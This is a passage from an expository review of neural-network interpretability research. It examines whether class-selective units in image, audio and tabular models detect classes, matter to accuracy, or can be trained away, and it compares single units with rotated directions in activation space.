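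None of the four units specifically detects ski resorts. Snow and trees occur in many scenes, and the network apparently recognises a ski resort by their combination. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to many classes matched a nameable concept best, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. The class selectivity index can miss units important to many classes, as it can the curve detector mentioned earlier.

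The same units help explain why adversarial attacks work. Such an attack changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. When the researchers made the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, sofas and people's heads.

Bau and colleagues tested more directly whether units control a network's output, using a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units most specific to trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 pictures, and the walls and windows behind the trees appeared instead. Switching on 20 units for doors added doors of a fitting size and style to buildings, but almost never added them to trees or the sky. Predicting what these units do therefore requires knowing what else is at that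 place in the picture, as well as the label "door". This falls somewhat short of what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability.

The scores for ski resorts also average the accuracy on ski resorts and on other scenes, so they don't show which kind of error a network made. A network that recognised every ski resort but also labelled 44.6 per cent of all other scenes as ski resorts would score (100 + 55.4)/2, or 77.7 per cent. The network with only 20 units left may therefore have been labelling far too many scenes as ski resorts. A network that never gave the answer "ski resort" would score 50 per cent, even if its output for that class was still higher for ski resorts than for other scenes. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to count correct and incorrect detections separately.

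### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Three measures from signal detection and information retrieval describe how well a unit detects a category. Each requires a threshold of activation above which the unit counts as having detected the category. The hit rate is the share of the category's pictures that activate the unit above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other pictures that do so. Precision is the share of the pictures above the threshold that belong to the category.

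Suppose a researcher tests a unit on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show butterflies.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies above the threshold | 9 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other pictures above the threshold | 1 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Hit rate | 9% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01% | 5% |
| Precision | 90% | 15% |

At the high threshold, the unit misses 91 out of 100 butterflies, but nine of the ten pictures that activate it show butterflies, so it looks like a butterfly detector to anyone who inspects only those ten. At the low threshold, it detects most of the butterflies, but five out of six pictures that activate it show something else.

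Gale, Bowers and colleagues compared such measures on about 5,200 units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They were responding in part to a 2015 paper by Zhou and others, which called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same object. The Monarch unit described earlier easily meets this criterion, since 59 of its top 60 images show Monarchs. But those 59 are under 5 per cent of all the Monarchs tested, so the unit resembles the example at its high threshold.

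Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that gave each unit the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The highest value for any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs, which requires a hit rate of at least 91 per cent and a false-alarm rate of at most 9 per cent. The test contained about 580 other pictures for every Monarch, so each percentage point of false alarms adds some 7,200 wrong pictures, nearly six times the number of Monarchs. As a result, nearly all the pictures above the unit's threshold were not Monarchs. Gale and colleagues put the share at over 99 per cent, though their other figures imply at most about 98 per cent.

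None of the units examined completely separated one class from the rest. The one that came closest responded more strongly to 8 per cent of the Monarch butterfly pictures than to any picture from another class. The class selectivity index made many more units look selective. It exceeded 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in layer fc7, while precision among the most activating images exceeded 0.9 for only 14.

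The group also tested whether people could interpret the units. Volunteers looked at sets of images, which a second network had generated to activate one unit per set as strongly as possible, and reported whether the images in each set had an object in common. At least 80 per cent of volunteers saw a common object for 59 per cent of the units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class. The same was true for only 4 per cent of units in the fifth convolutional layer and 3 per cent in fc6.

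Finally, they examined units in two other networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that Zhou and others had labelled as bus detectors. They tested the units on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. Of the 100 pictures that activated each unit most, at least 40 showed something else. The units did respond more strongly to buses than to other pictures. One in VGG-16 responded about ten times as strongly to buses on average, but it was also active for 49 per cent of the other pictures.

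One objection is that these tests are hard to pass when a category is rare. If only one person in a thousand has a disease, a medical test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces mostly false alarms, yet doctors may still find it useful. Informedness makes the problem worse because it gives the same weight to a percentage point of hits as to a percentage point of false alarms, even when the false alarms involve many more pictures. A threshold chosen using informedness therefore tends to let in many wrong pictures.

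Much of the disagreement is about the word "detector". Bau and colleagues present one unit of their VGG-16 network as an airplane detector because a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, weighting both groups equally. This is an informedness of 0.71, lower than that of the Monarch unit Gale and colleagues reject. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit's errors were evenly divided between the two groups and all classes were equally common, only about one in 85 pictures that put the unit above the threshold would show an airplane.

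Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of standard is a matter of terminology. They suggest, as one reasonable minimum, that a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. On the assumptions above, the airplane unit would fail the second condition by a wide margin. Calling it an "airplane detector" could lead someone explaining the network to infer that an airplane is present when the unit is active. That inference would usually be wrong, even though the unit carries a good deal of information about airplanes.

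### Units that matter without detecting

Gale and colleagues accept that removing a selective unit tends to harm performance on the corresponding class more than on others. They think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in that class, which is enough to explain the harm even if the unit doesn't detect the class itself.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show ski resorts, that a snow unit is active for all of them and for 400 other snowy scenes, and that the network classifies a picture as a ski resort only when its units for snow, slopes and houses are all active. As a detector of ski resorts, the snow unit has a precision of only 20 per cent. Yet without it the network would miss every ski resort, because the classification requires all three units.

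A unit with a low hit rate can still matter, because activity below a researcher's threshold reaches the next layer. But setting a unit to zero cannot change the network's answer for a picture in which the unit was already at zero, so the bed unit must have been active, at least weakly, in 23 per cent or more of the hostel photographs.

In an extreme case, a unit could affect accuracy without carrying any information. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every picture and raises the score for "bedroom". Removing it lowers that score by the same amount for every picture, so the network misses the bedrooms it had recognised by only a small margin. Accuracy on bedrooms falls, although the unit never distinguished a bedroom from anything else.

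Something similar happens in models that take in speech and answer in text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asked such models to judge from a person's description of a picture whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons that were active more often for one group than the other by the widest margin, set them to zero, and compared the effect with that of zeroing random sets of the same size in each layer. Five of eight models did the task well enough for the experiment, and in three of these, removing the selected neurons shifted the answers far more than removing random ones. One model switched its answer to "impaired" for 88 per cent of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16 per cent when random sets were removed.

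But removing the neurons shifted most speakers' scores by a similar amount. For the four sets of neurons with the largest effects, a constant shift explained between 61 and 91 per cent of the mean squared change. The models still ranked the speakers in nearly the same order, and the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on any one threshold, fell by at most 0.06. The neurons mostly affected the position of the boundary between healthy and impaired, and had much less effect on how well the model separated the two groups.

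The information about impairment was not concentrated in these neurons either. A linear readout trained on their activity separated the groups with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.97, but readouts from random neurons did about as well. The selected neurons did better only when the readout could use very few neurons, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

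This possibility also affects how to read the results for bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues use "class accuracy" to mean the network's own hit rate for a class. That rate would fall if the network lost evidence about beds, or if it merely became less likely to answer "bedroom". In the second case, the network would also mistake fewer other scenes for bedrooms. Lost evidence is the more plausible explanation for the bed unit, since the damage occurred in two kinds of room that contain beds. Counting false alarms or comparing the rankings of scores would test this explanation.

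### Class-specific neurons in audio models

Other recent experiments on sound have found more specific effects, but only with some methods of selecting neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, had three models recognise emotions in speech. They selected neurons for each emotion by several methods and removed 0.5 per cent of all neurons in the part of the network they studied.

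The two best methods compare how often a neuron is active for one emotion with how often it is active for others. With these methods, accuracy on the chosen emotion fell by 11 to 15 points, averaged over three speech datasets, while accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than 2 points on average. Equally large random sets of neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Amplifying the neurons these methods selected raised accuracy on the chosen emotion by 2 to 3 points.

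A method that selected neurons with low entropy, meaning that their activity was concentrated on a few emotions, did much worse. In two of the models, removing the neurons with the lowest entropy changed accuracy on their preferred emotion by about a point or less, and in the third it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. This may be because entropy doesn't measure how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron that is active 1 per cent of the time for anger and never for anything else has the lowest possible entropy, but removing it can have only a small effect.

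Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, also used entropy, but they first excluded rarely active neurons and afterwards kept those most often active for a class. They studied an audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained without labels to predict hidden parts of sounds. They looked for neurons specific to classes the model had never been taught, such as languages, emotions and musical genres, and found some for nearly every class. A network of the same design trained with labels had about half as many per class, and on average it had them for 87 per cent of the classes.

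The method always selects a fixed share of the neurons, those with the lowest entropy, however selective they are, so these counts do not show that the neurons are good detectors. Many neurons also served more than one class. Anger and happiness, which both tend to involve agitated speech, shared 22 neurons, and classical music and jazz shared 26.

Kawamura and colleagues removed these shared neurons and tested the model again. Removing the 22 neurons worsened recognition of anger and happiness but changed little for the other emotions. Removing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. For music, removing the 26 neurons improved recognition of country and pop, and the paper reports no drop for classical music or jazz, both of which the intact model had recognised perfectly. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too heavily on these neurons and so misclassified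 some country and pop. If so, the neurons affected the model's answers mainly for classes other than the ones they were selected for.

### A search for grandmother cells in medical tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for highly selective neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency records and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital or need intensive care. They checked whether any of its 2,304 neurons responded to a single diagnosis or group of diagnoses.

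The neurons were ranked for each diagnosis by how much information their activity carried about it. A neuron's score for a diagnosis is the negative logarithm of the share of neurons that carry at least as much information about it, so the top neuron of the 2,304 scores log 2,304, or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity is the share of its total score across all diagnoses that comes from a single diagnosis.

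Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis, and the highest selectivity was 0.73. For each of the four tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron that best combined a high score with high selectivity. The result was statistically significant for two of these neurons, one associated with congenital malformations and the other with transport accidents. Their scores ranked fifth and seventh among the 2,304 neurons. The researchers conclude that they found no grandmother cells, only moderately selective neurons.

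Even this moderate selectivity is relative, since a neuron can rank first for a diagnosis when every neuron carries very little information about that diagnosis. The ranking does not include a hit rate or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot use it to judge how reliably the neuron's activity indicates the diagnosis.

A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used a newer version of TabPFN and replaced the ranks with the amount of information itself. It tested significance by shuffling the diagnoses among patients. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons passed this test for both the strength and the selectivity of their response. The best results were for other diagnoses, including mental disorders, heart failure and cancer, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. Because the two studies differ in the model, the measure and the choice of patients, this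 is not a failed replication, but it gives no support to the earlier findings about the two neurons. Neither study removed any neurons, so neither shows whether TabPFN's predictions depend on the selective ones.

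## Training networks for and against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a term for class selectivity to the loss. They did this because removing a class-selective unit from a trained network cannot show whether training could have produced an equally accurate network without such units, and because the link between batch normalisation and lower selectivity was only a correlation.

### The selectivity term

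Training an image classifier normally minimises the cross-entropy. For one picture, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 0.69 for a probability of one half. Leavitt and Morcos minimised

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI.

The first term is the cross-entropy, summed over all classes c. Here ŷ_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, μ_SI is the network's mean class selectivity index and α is a number the researchers choose. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training.

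With α at −1, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the selectivity term of the loss by 0.13. The total loss therefore falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. A rise of 0.13 corresponds to a fall of about 12 per cent in the typical probability of the correct class. The size of α thus determines how much accuracy can be lost in training for a given change in selectivity.

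The method works because the index is differentiable, so it is possible to calculate during training how a small change in any weight would affect it. Precision among the pictures that most activate a unit could not be used this way because it changes in jumps.

Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the average. If 64 units in one layer average 0.2 and 512 units in another average 0.6, the mean of the two layers is 0.4, but the mean of all the units is 0.56. They left out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective for the network to classify.

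### Less selective networks

Leavitt and Morcos ran their main experiments with a ResNet18, an eighteen-layer relative of the ResNet-50, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. They also trained a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

With α at −1, the ResNet18 networks correctly classified 53.60 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures on average, compared with 51.57 per cent after ordinary training. Every tested value of α between −0.1 and −2.5 raised accuracy significantly. At −3 the gain had disappeared, and beyond −3.5 the penalty increasingly reduced accuracy.

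| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity with the penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.03 points higher |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
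| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

The penalty improved accuracy only in the ResNet18. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the ResNet20 learns more than three times as much selectivity as it needs for its best accuracy, but accuracy had already dropped significantly when they cut selectivity to a third. Their more cautious claim, that selectivity can be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, fits the data better. Even so, a network that loses only 2 points of accuracy after a twentyfold reduction evidently doesn't need units with a strong average preference for one class.

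The effect of penalising selectivity depended on depth. Penalising only the first three layers improved the ResNet18 and made little or no difference to the ResNet20. Applying the same penalty to the last three layers raised the ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered the ResNet20's. Selectivity seems to be more useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

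### More selective networks

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at an α of 0.1, the smallest value Leavitt and Morcos tried. At an α of 5, the accuracy of the ResNet18 fell to about 25 per cent, which is less than half that of an ordinarily trained network but far above the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 200 classes. Rewarding selectivity in the last three layers alone also reduced accuracy, although these layers feed an output that has to be selective.

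A high selectivity index can come from units that have almost stopped working, so the researchers tested whether this explained the loss of accuracy. In the ResNet20, strongly rewarding selectivity left many units dead, meaning that they output zero for every picture. A dead ReLU unit cannot recover through training, because small changes to its weights leave its output at zero and its gradient is therefore zero. The researchers repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which turn negative sums into small negative outputs, and accuracy still collapsed even though no units died.

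The other possibility was that units had become silent for most pictures and weakly active for a few pictures of one class. This happened at extreme settings, but only after accuracy had fallen. In the ResNet20, accuracy was already down by 5 per cent at α = 0.7, while most units still responded to more than 80 per cent of the pictures.

### Whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

The penalty applies to single units, so training could reduce it by spreading the same selectivity over several of them. For example, if class A produces activations of (3, 1) in two units and class B produces (1, 3), each unit has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. But tripling the first activation and then subtracting the second gives 8 for class A and 0 for class B, so this combination has an index of 1. The next layer can use the combination as easily as it could use a perfectly selective unit.

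Leavitt and Morcos first looked for such a change with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given the activations of a layer in two networks, CCA finds the weighted sums of units in one that correlate best with weighted sums in the other. They used these correlations to calculate a distance between the two layers, which is zero if their activations differ only by rotation or rescaling.

Networks that start from different random weights never match exactly, so the researchers used the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 networks trained with a given penalty as a baseline. They compared these with the 400 distances between those networks and the 20 trained without a penalty. The penalised networks were further from ordinary networks than from one another at every value of α except −0.1 in the ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty had only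 rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should have been similar.

This shows that the penalty did more than change the axes, but CCA compares whole layers, so it cannot show that class selectivity is what changed. The baseline is also incomplete. If ordinary networks vary more among themselves than penalised ones do, the distances between the two groups could exceed the baseline for that reason alone.

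The second check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for perpendicular axes that made the mean selectivity index as high as possible. They chose the axes on one set of images and measured the index on another. The result estimates how much selectivity a rotation could recover, and they treat it as an upper bound. This bound, averaged over the layers, fell as the penalty grew stronger in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from the units' axes, the bound would have stayed the same.

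The bound was always higher than the selectivity of the units. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers calculated the index. Because positions along a new axis can be negative, the researchers first shifted the positions to make the lowest one zero. This shift alone can raise the index. For example, a unit with a mean activation of 1.2 for its preferred class and 1.0 for the others has an index of 0.09. If its lowest activation is 0.8, the shift reduces the means to 0.4 and 0.2 and raises the index to 0.33.

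A unit can also avoid the penalty by adding a constant to all its activations. This lowers its index, and the next layer can easily subtract the constant. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1.02 for cats and 1.00 for everything else. Its index is only 0.01, but if its activation never varies by more than 0.005 within a class, it separates cats perfectly from everything else. So a network's mean index can be close to zero even when its units carry information about single classes.

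Both checks give some protection against this problem. Added constants do not affect CCA, and the shift keeps them from affecting the search for selective axes. Leavitt and Morcos also found that the penalty lowered the units' precision. Adding a constant would not have changed precision, which depends only on which pictures activate a unit most. At least part of the fall in selectivity was therefore real, although the index may exaggerate its size.

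In the last two convolutional layers, however, the upper bound was nearly the same with and without the penalty. If the penalty made single units less selective there, as it did in the network as a whole, the lost selectivity was still available along other directions. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output layer weakens the penalty's effect. To classify accurately, a network probably needs directions near its output along which the classes differ, though these need not line up with single units. This is because the output layer calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so each score is a position along a direction in the preceding layer.

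### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" here must mean that a network needs selective units to become accurate, and the experiments are good evidence against that. They are much weaker evidence about what an ordinary network does with the selective units it has. In the earlier example of four coloured shapes, the network with one unit per object uses those units, even though another network can do without them. Similarly, even if a penalised network recognised bedrooms without a bed unit, the network that Zhou and colleagues studied might still have used its bed unit.

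A network with a low average index can also contain a few very selective units. If a tenth of the units have an index of 0.85 and the rest have 0.15, the mean is 0.22, the same as for the most accurate ResNet18 networks. The mean therefore doesn't show whether those networks kept a small number of specialised units that did important work. The ResNet20 with a mean of about 0.01 could contain far fewer such units.

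The finding that selectivity is not sufficient is less informative. The added term rewards a unit for preferring any class, without requiring different units to prefer different classes. A layer whose units all respond only to cats would receive the largest possible reward but could not distinguish dogs from ships. In early layers, the reward also discourages units from responding to edges and curves, which many classes share. Low accuracy under a strong reward therefore shows that maximising this index produces a poor code, but not that the selective units in ordinary networks do harm.

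The ResNet18's 2-point gain from removing some selectivity does not establish that selectivity was harming the network. Many penalties improve accuracy on new pictures by making it harder for a network to memorise its training data, and this one may have worked in the same way. Positive and negative α had opposite effects, which shows that not every term added to the loss helps. But a penalty that forces units to respond to many classes also changes what else they can learn, so these effects don't establish that selectivity was the problem either. Researchers could test these explanations with a penalty that constrains the units about as strongly but targets something unrelated to the classes, such as the overall brightness of a picture.

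Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that their results cover only convolutional networks trained to classify images, and may reflect peculiarities of the benchmarks. Both benchmarks consist of small images, and CIFAR-10 has just ten classes. A task with so few classes may leave a network with many spare units, making it easier for the network to do without any particular kind of unit.

### Corrupted and adversarial pictures

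A code might be useful for more than accuracy on clean pictures. Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kinds of network on altered pictures in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) and a longer version, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020). Some pictures had ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, and others had adversarial changes, which the researchers calculated from the network's weights.

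Less selective networks were more robust to ordinary image corruptions. According to the longer version, the ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 13.5 to 17 per cent as selectivity fell. Since the penalty also improved accuracy on clean pictures, the researchers also checked the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. By this measure, lower selectivity helped with 12 of 15 types of corruption on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10. Lower selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

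More selective networks held up better against adversarial changes, the opposite of the result for ordinary corruption. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information over many units dilutes the effect of ordinary corruption. Suppose a class score is the average of 100 units and a corruption shifts each unit at random by about 1. The shifts mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.1. An attacker who can push all 100 units by 1 in the same direction moves the score by 1, as much as if it depended on a single unit.

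Dilution explains why a distributed code doesn't protect a network from attacks, but not why it would make the network more vulnerable. To explain this, Leavitt and Morcos measured how much a network's output changes when the image changes slightly, and found that it changes more in less selective networks. They also counted the dimensions needed to describe 90 per cent of the variation in each layer's activations. In the early layers, less selective networks used more dimensions, and attacks changed the activations along more dimensions than ordinary corruptions did. More dimensions may give an attacker more ways to change the network's answer, but the evidence for this part of the explanation is correlational.

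The longer version also tested the relationship in reverse. AugMix, which trains networks on mixtures of altered pictures to make them resistant to corruption, lowered class selectivity, while training on adversarial pictures raised it. Neither method penalises or rewards selectivity directly, so the link between selectivity and robustness is less likely to be an accident of the added loss term. The results also make "harmful" too broad a description of selectivity, because it reduces accuracy on blurred pictures but protects against attacks.

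### The first epoch of training

Meta AI (2020), summarizing this research, asked why networks learn class selectivity if they can perform well without it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for an answer early in training (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*). They trained ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet collection, which also tested the earlier findings on a larger task. A ResNet-50 has four successive groups of layers, or modules.

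Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules it fell within a few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last it stayed high. To find out whether the early peak mattered, Ranadive and colleagues removed units at different stages of training, beginning with the most selective. Removing units from the first and third modules damaged the network more in its first epochs than later in training. This pattern was less clear in the second module.

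However, removing units in random order did even more damage at every stage, except in the last module. The selective units in the first three modules mattered more early in training than later, but even then the network did not depend on them more than on other units, unless redundancy hid their importance.

In the more direct experiment, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three modules, with α at −20, and varied when the penalty began. Networks penalised from the start learned much less well. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, networks did almost as well as ordinary ones, even though −20 is a far stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos had found networks could tolerate throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is necessary during a critical period, mainly the first epoch.

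Two of their results qualify this conclusion. A penalty applied only during the first four epochs did no permanent damage, and the network had caught up by epoch 20. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start. The damage lasted only when the penalty was strong and continued from the start of training to the end.

A penalty of that size may also have disrupted training simply because it was about as large as the classification loss. At a mean selectivity of 0.35, an α of −20 adds 7 to the loss, while a network that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. In the first epoch, when the network can hardly classify anything, reducing selectivity could therefore lower the loss as much as learning the task. By epoch 5 the network already has useful features, which further training can preserve while it lowers selectivity.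 To show that selectivity itself matters early on, the researchers would have to compare this penalty with an equally large one on some other property.

Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help either. Both rewards and penalties biased the networks' early predictions towards a few classes.

Ranadive and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the early peak. They found that activations in early and late layers were much more similar at the start of training than later, which suggests that the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer. At that stage, early layers could learn crude signs of particular classes and pass them almost unchanged to the output through connections that skip the layers in between. As training continues, later layers learn to combine more general features, and the crude signs lose their importance.

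On this account, many selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from an earlier stage of training. Penalizing selectivity from epoch 5 onward did little harm, which supports this. If the account is right, a selective unit in one of these layers may reflect how the network learned and have little bearing on how it now classifies pictures. The last module is different, since its units stayed selective and removing the most selective ones did more damage than removing units at random.

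### Falsifiable hypotheses about neurons

Drawing a broader lesson from these experiments, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers too often accept an account of a network because it is easy to picture, without stating what result would prove it wrong. Their two main examples are single-neuron studies and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a decision. Some saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones, so the maps could hardly have depended on what the network had learned.

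Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of random noise. An algorithm that searches for the picture with the strongest response may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like noise. If each of the 12,288 colour values in a 64-by-64 picture varies around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the typical noise picture lies about 111 units (√12,288) from plain grey, and practically none lie close to it. Grey is the most probable single picture and the centre of the distribution, but a researcher who saw only the grey square would misunderstand what normally activates the neuron.

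Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim in stages. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network, which cannot be falsified because nobody has defined "foundation". A prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them would not show whether the network uses them. A prediction that removing them lowers accuracy is better because it concerns cause and effect.

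The strongest version of their hypothesis specifies a feature, such as curves, and predicts that removing a neuron will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity for curves. It also includes the rival prediction that, if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves but does not align with any one neuron should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

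This version would have prevented some of the confusion in the earlier ablation studies, because it specifies the pictures on which performance should drop and what to compare the drop with. But it treats the experiment as a test of whether selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, and Leavitt and Morcos had explained why ablation cannot test that. Redundant curve neurons could also make the prediction fail. The comparison between neurons and directions is better suited to testing what a trained network relies on.

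Leavitt and Morcos also recommend that researchers turn from single neurons to distributed representations. Their experiments with the penalty support only part of this advice, by showing that class selectivity in single units is a poor guide to what a network needs to perform well. In most layers, the penalty also reduced the class selectivity that any rotation of the axes could recover, and accuracy barely fell. Outside the last layers, this result counts against class-selective directions about as much as against class-selective neurons. It suggests that researchers should not be looking for whole classes in those layers. The experiments do not settle whether features such as curves lie along single units or along other directions.

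## Single neurons compared with other directions in activation space

If single units are the natural parts of a network, a random direction in the same layer should be harder to interpret than a unit, and removing it should do less damage to particular answers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no difference in how easy the two are to interpret.

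They searched a set of new pictures for those that activated a given unit most, then drew a random direction v in activation space and searched for the pictures furthest along it. A picture's position along v is the inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is the activation vector for picture x. They did this with a network trained on MNIST digits and with AlexNet.

They judged coherence by looking at the pictures. One MNIST unit seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction seemed to respond to either a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. In AlexNet, the pictures furthest along a random direction also seemed to belong together. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units", that contains the semantic information.

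This is a weak test, because almost any direction can pass it. Suppose the pictures of each digit form a tight cluster in activation space. A random direction then puts the clusters in some order, and the pictures furthest along it nearly all come from the same cluster. Whichever direction is chosen, these pictures look alike because the network has grouped the digits. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that such an analysis covers only a subset of the inputs and doesn't explain the network's behaviour on the rest.

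### Rotating a layer

A fairer comparison replaces all the axes of a layer at once. A rotation does this while keeping the axes at right angles to one another and leaving every distance between activation vectors unchanged. Suppose unit A detects cats and unit B detects cars. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives the new axes P = (A − B)/√2 and R = (A + B)/√2.

| Picture | A | B | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
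| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

R responds equally to cats and cars, and P is zero both when neither is present and when both are. P and R each mix the signals that A and B kept separate, but no information is lost, because (P + R)/√2 equals A and (R − P)/√2 equals B.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether real units lose their meaning in the same way. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels mark exact pixels. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, then divided the area these places shared with a concept by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector if this ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), exceeded 0.04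 for its best-matching concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

The criterion is lenient. If a unit marks as many pixels as the concept covers, an overlap of about 8 per cent is enough. However, Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

They applied the test to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. After a full random rotation, the layer had 80 per cent fewer detectors. Larger partial rotations removed more detectors than smaller ones. In a longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both.

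The count slightly favours the units because it includes only the high end of each axis. A rotated axis also has a negative end, which a unit after a ReLU lacks. In the example, the negative end of P would indicate cars. The opposite of a random direction is just as random, so counting both ends should at most double the number of detectors. The rotated layer would still have no more than about 40 per cent of the original number.

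The longer paper also helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the pictures furthest along a rotated axis looked highly consistent, but the axis matched the concept less well over the whole collection. The choice of layer may matter too, because rotation reduces selectivity less in a layer whose units already respond to a mix of concepts. Szegedy and colleagues drew their conclusion about high layers, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in AlexNet's fully connected layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For example, the picture generated to activate one fc6 unit combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

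In the 2018 study that described the bed unit, Zhou and colleagues compared removing single units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero, rotated back and measured the accuracy on each class. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. Overall accuracy also fell more when they removed a unit, but the difference was tiny.

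Part of this result follows from sparse activity. For each picture, the squared coordinates along any 256 perpendicular axes add up to the squared length of the activation vector, so a random direction accounts for 1/256 of that total on average. A unit that is active for only a few kinds of scene accounts for much more than that in pictures of those scenes and for nothing in the others. Removing it would concentrate the damage in a few classes even if nobody could name what it responds to.

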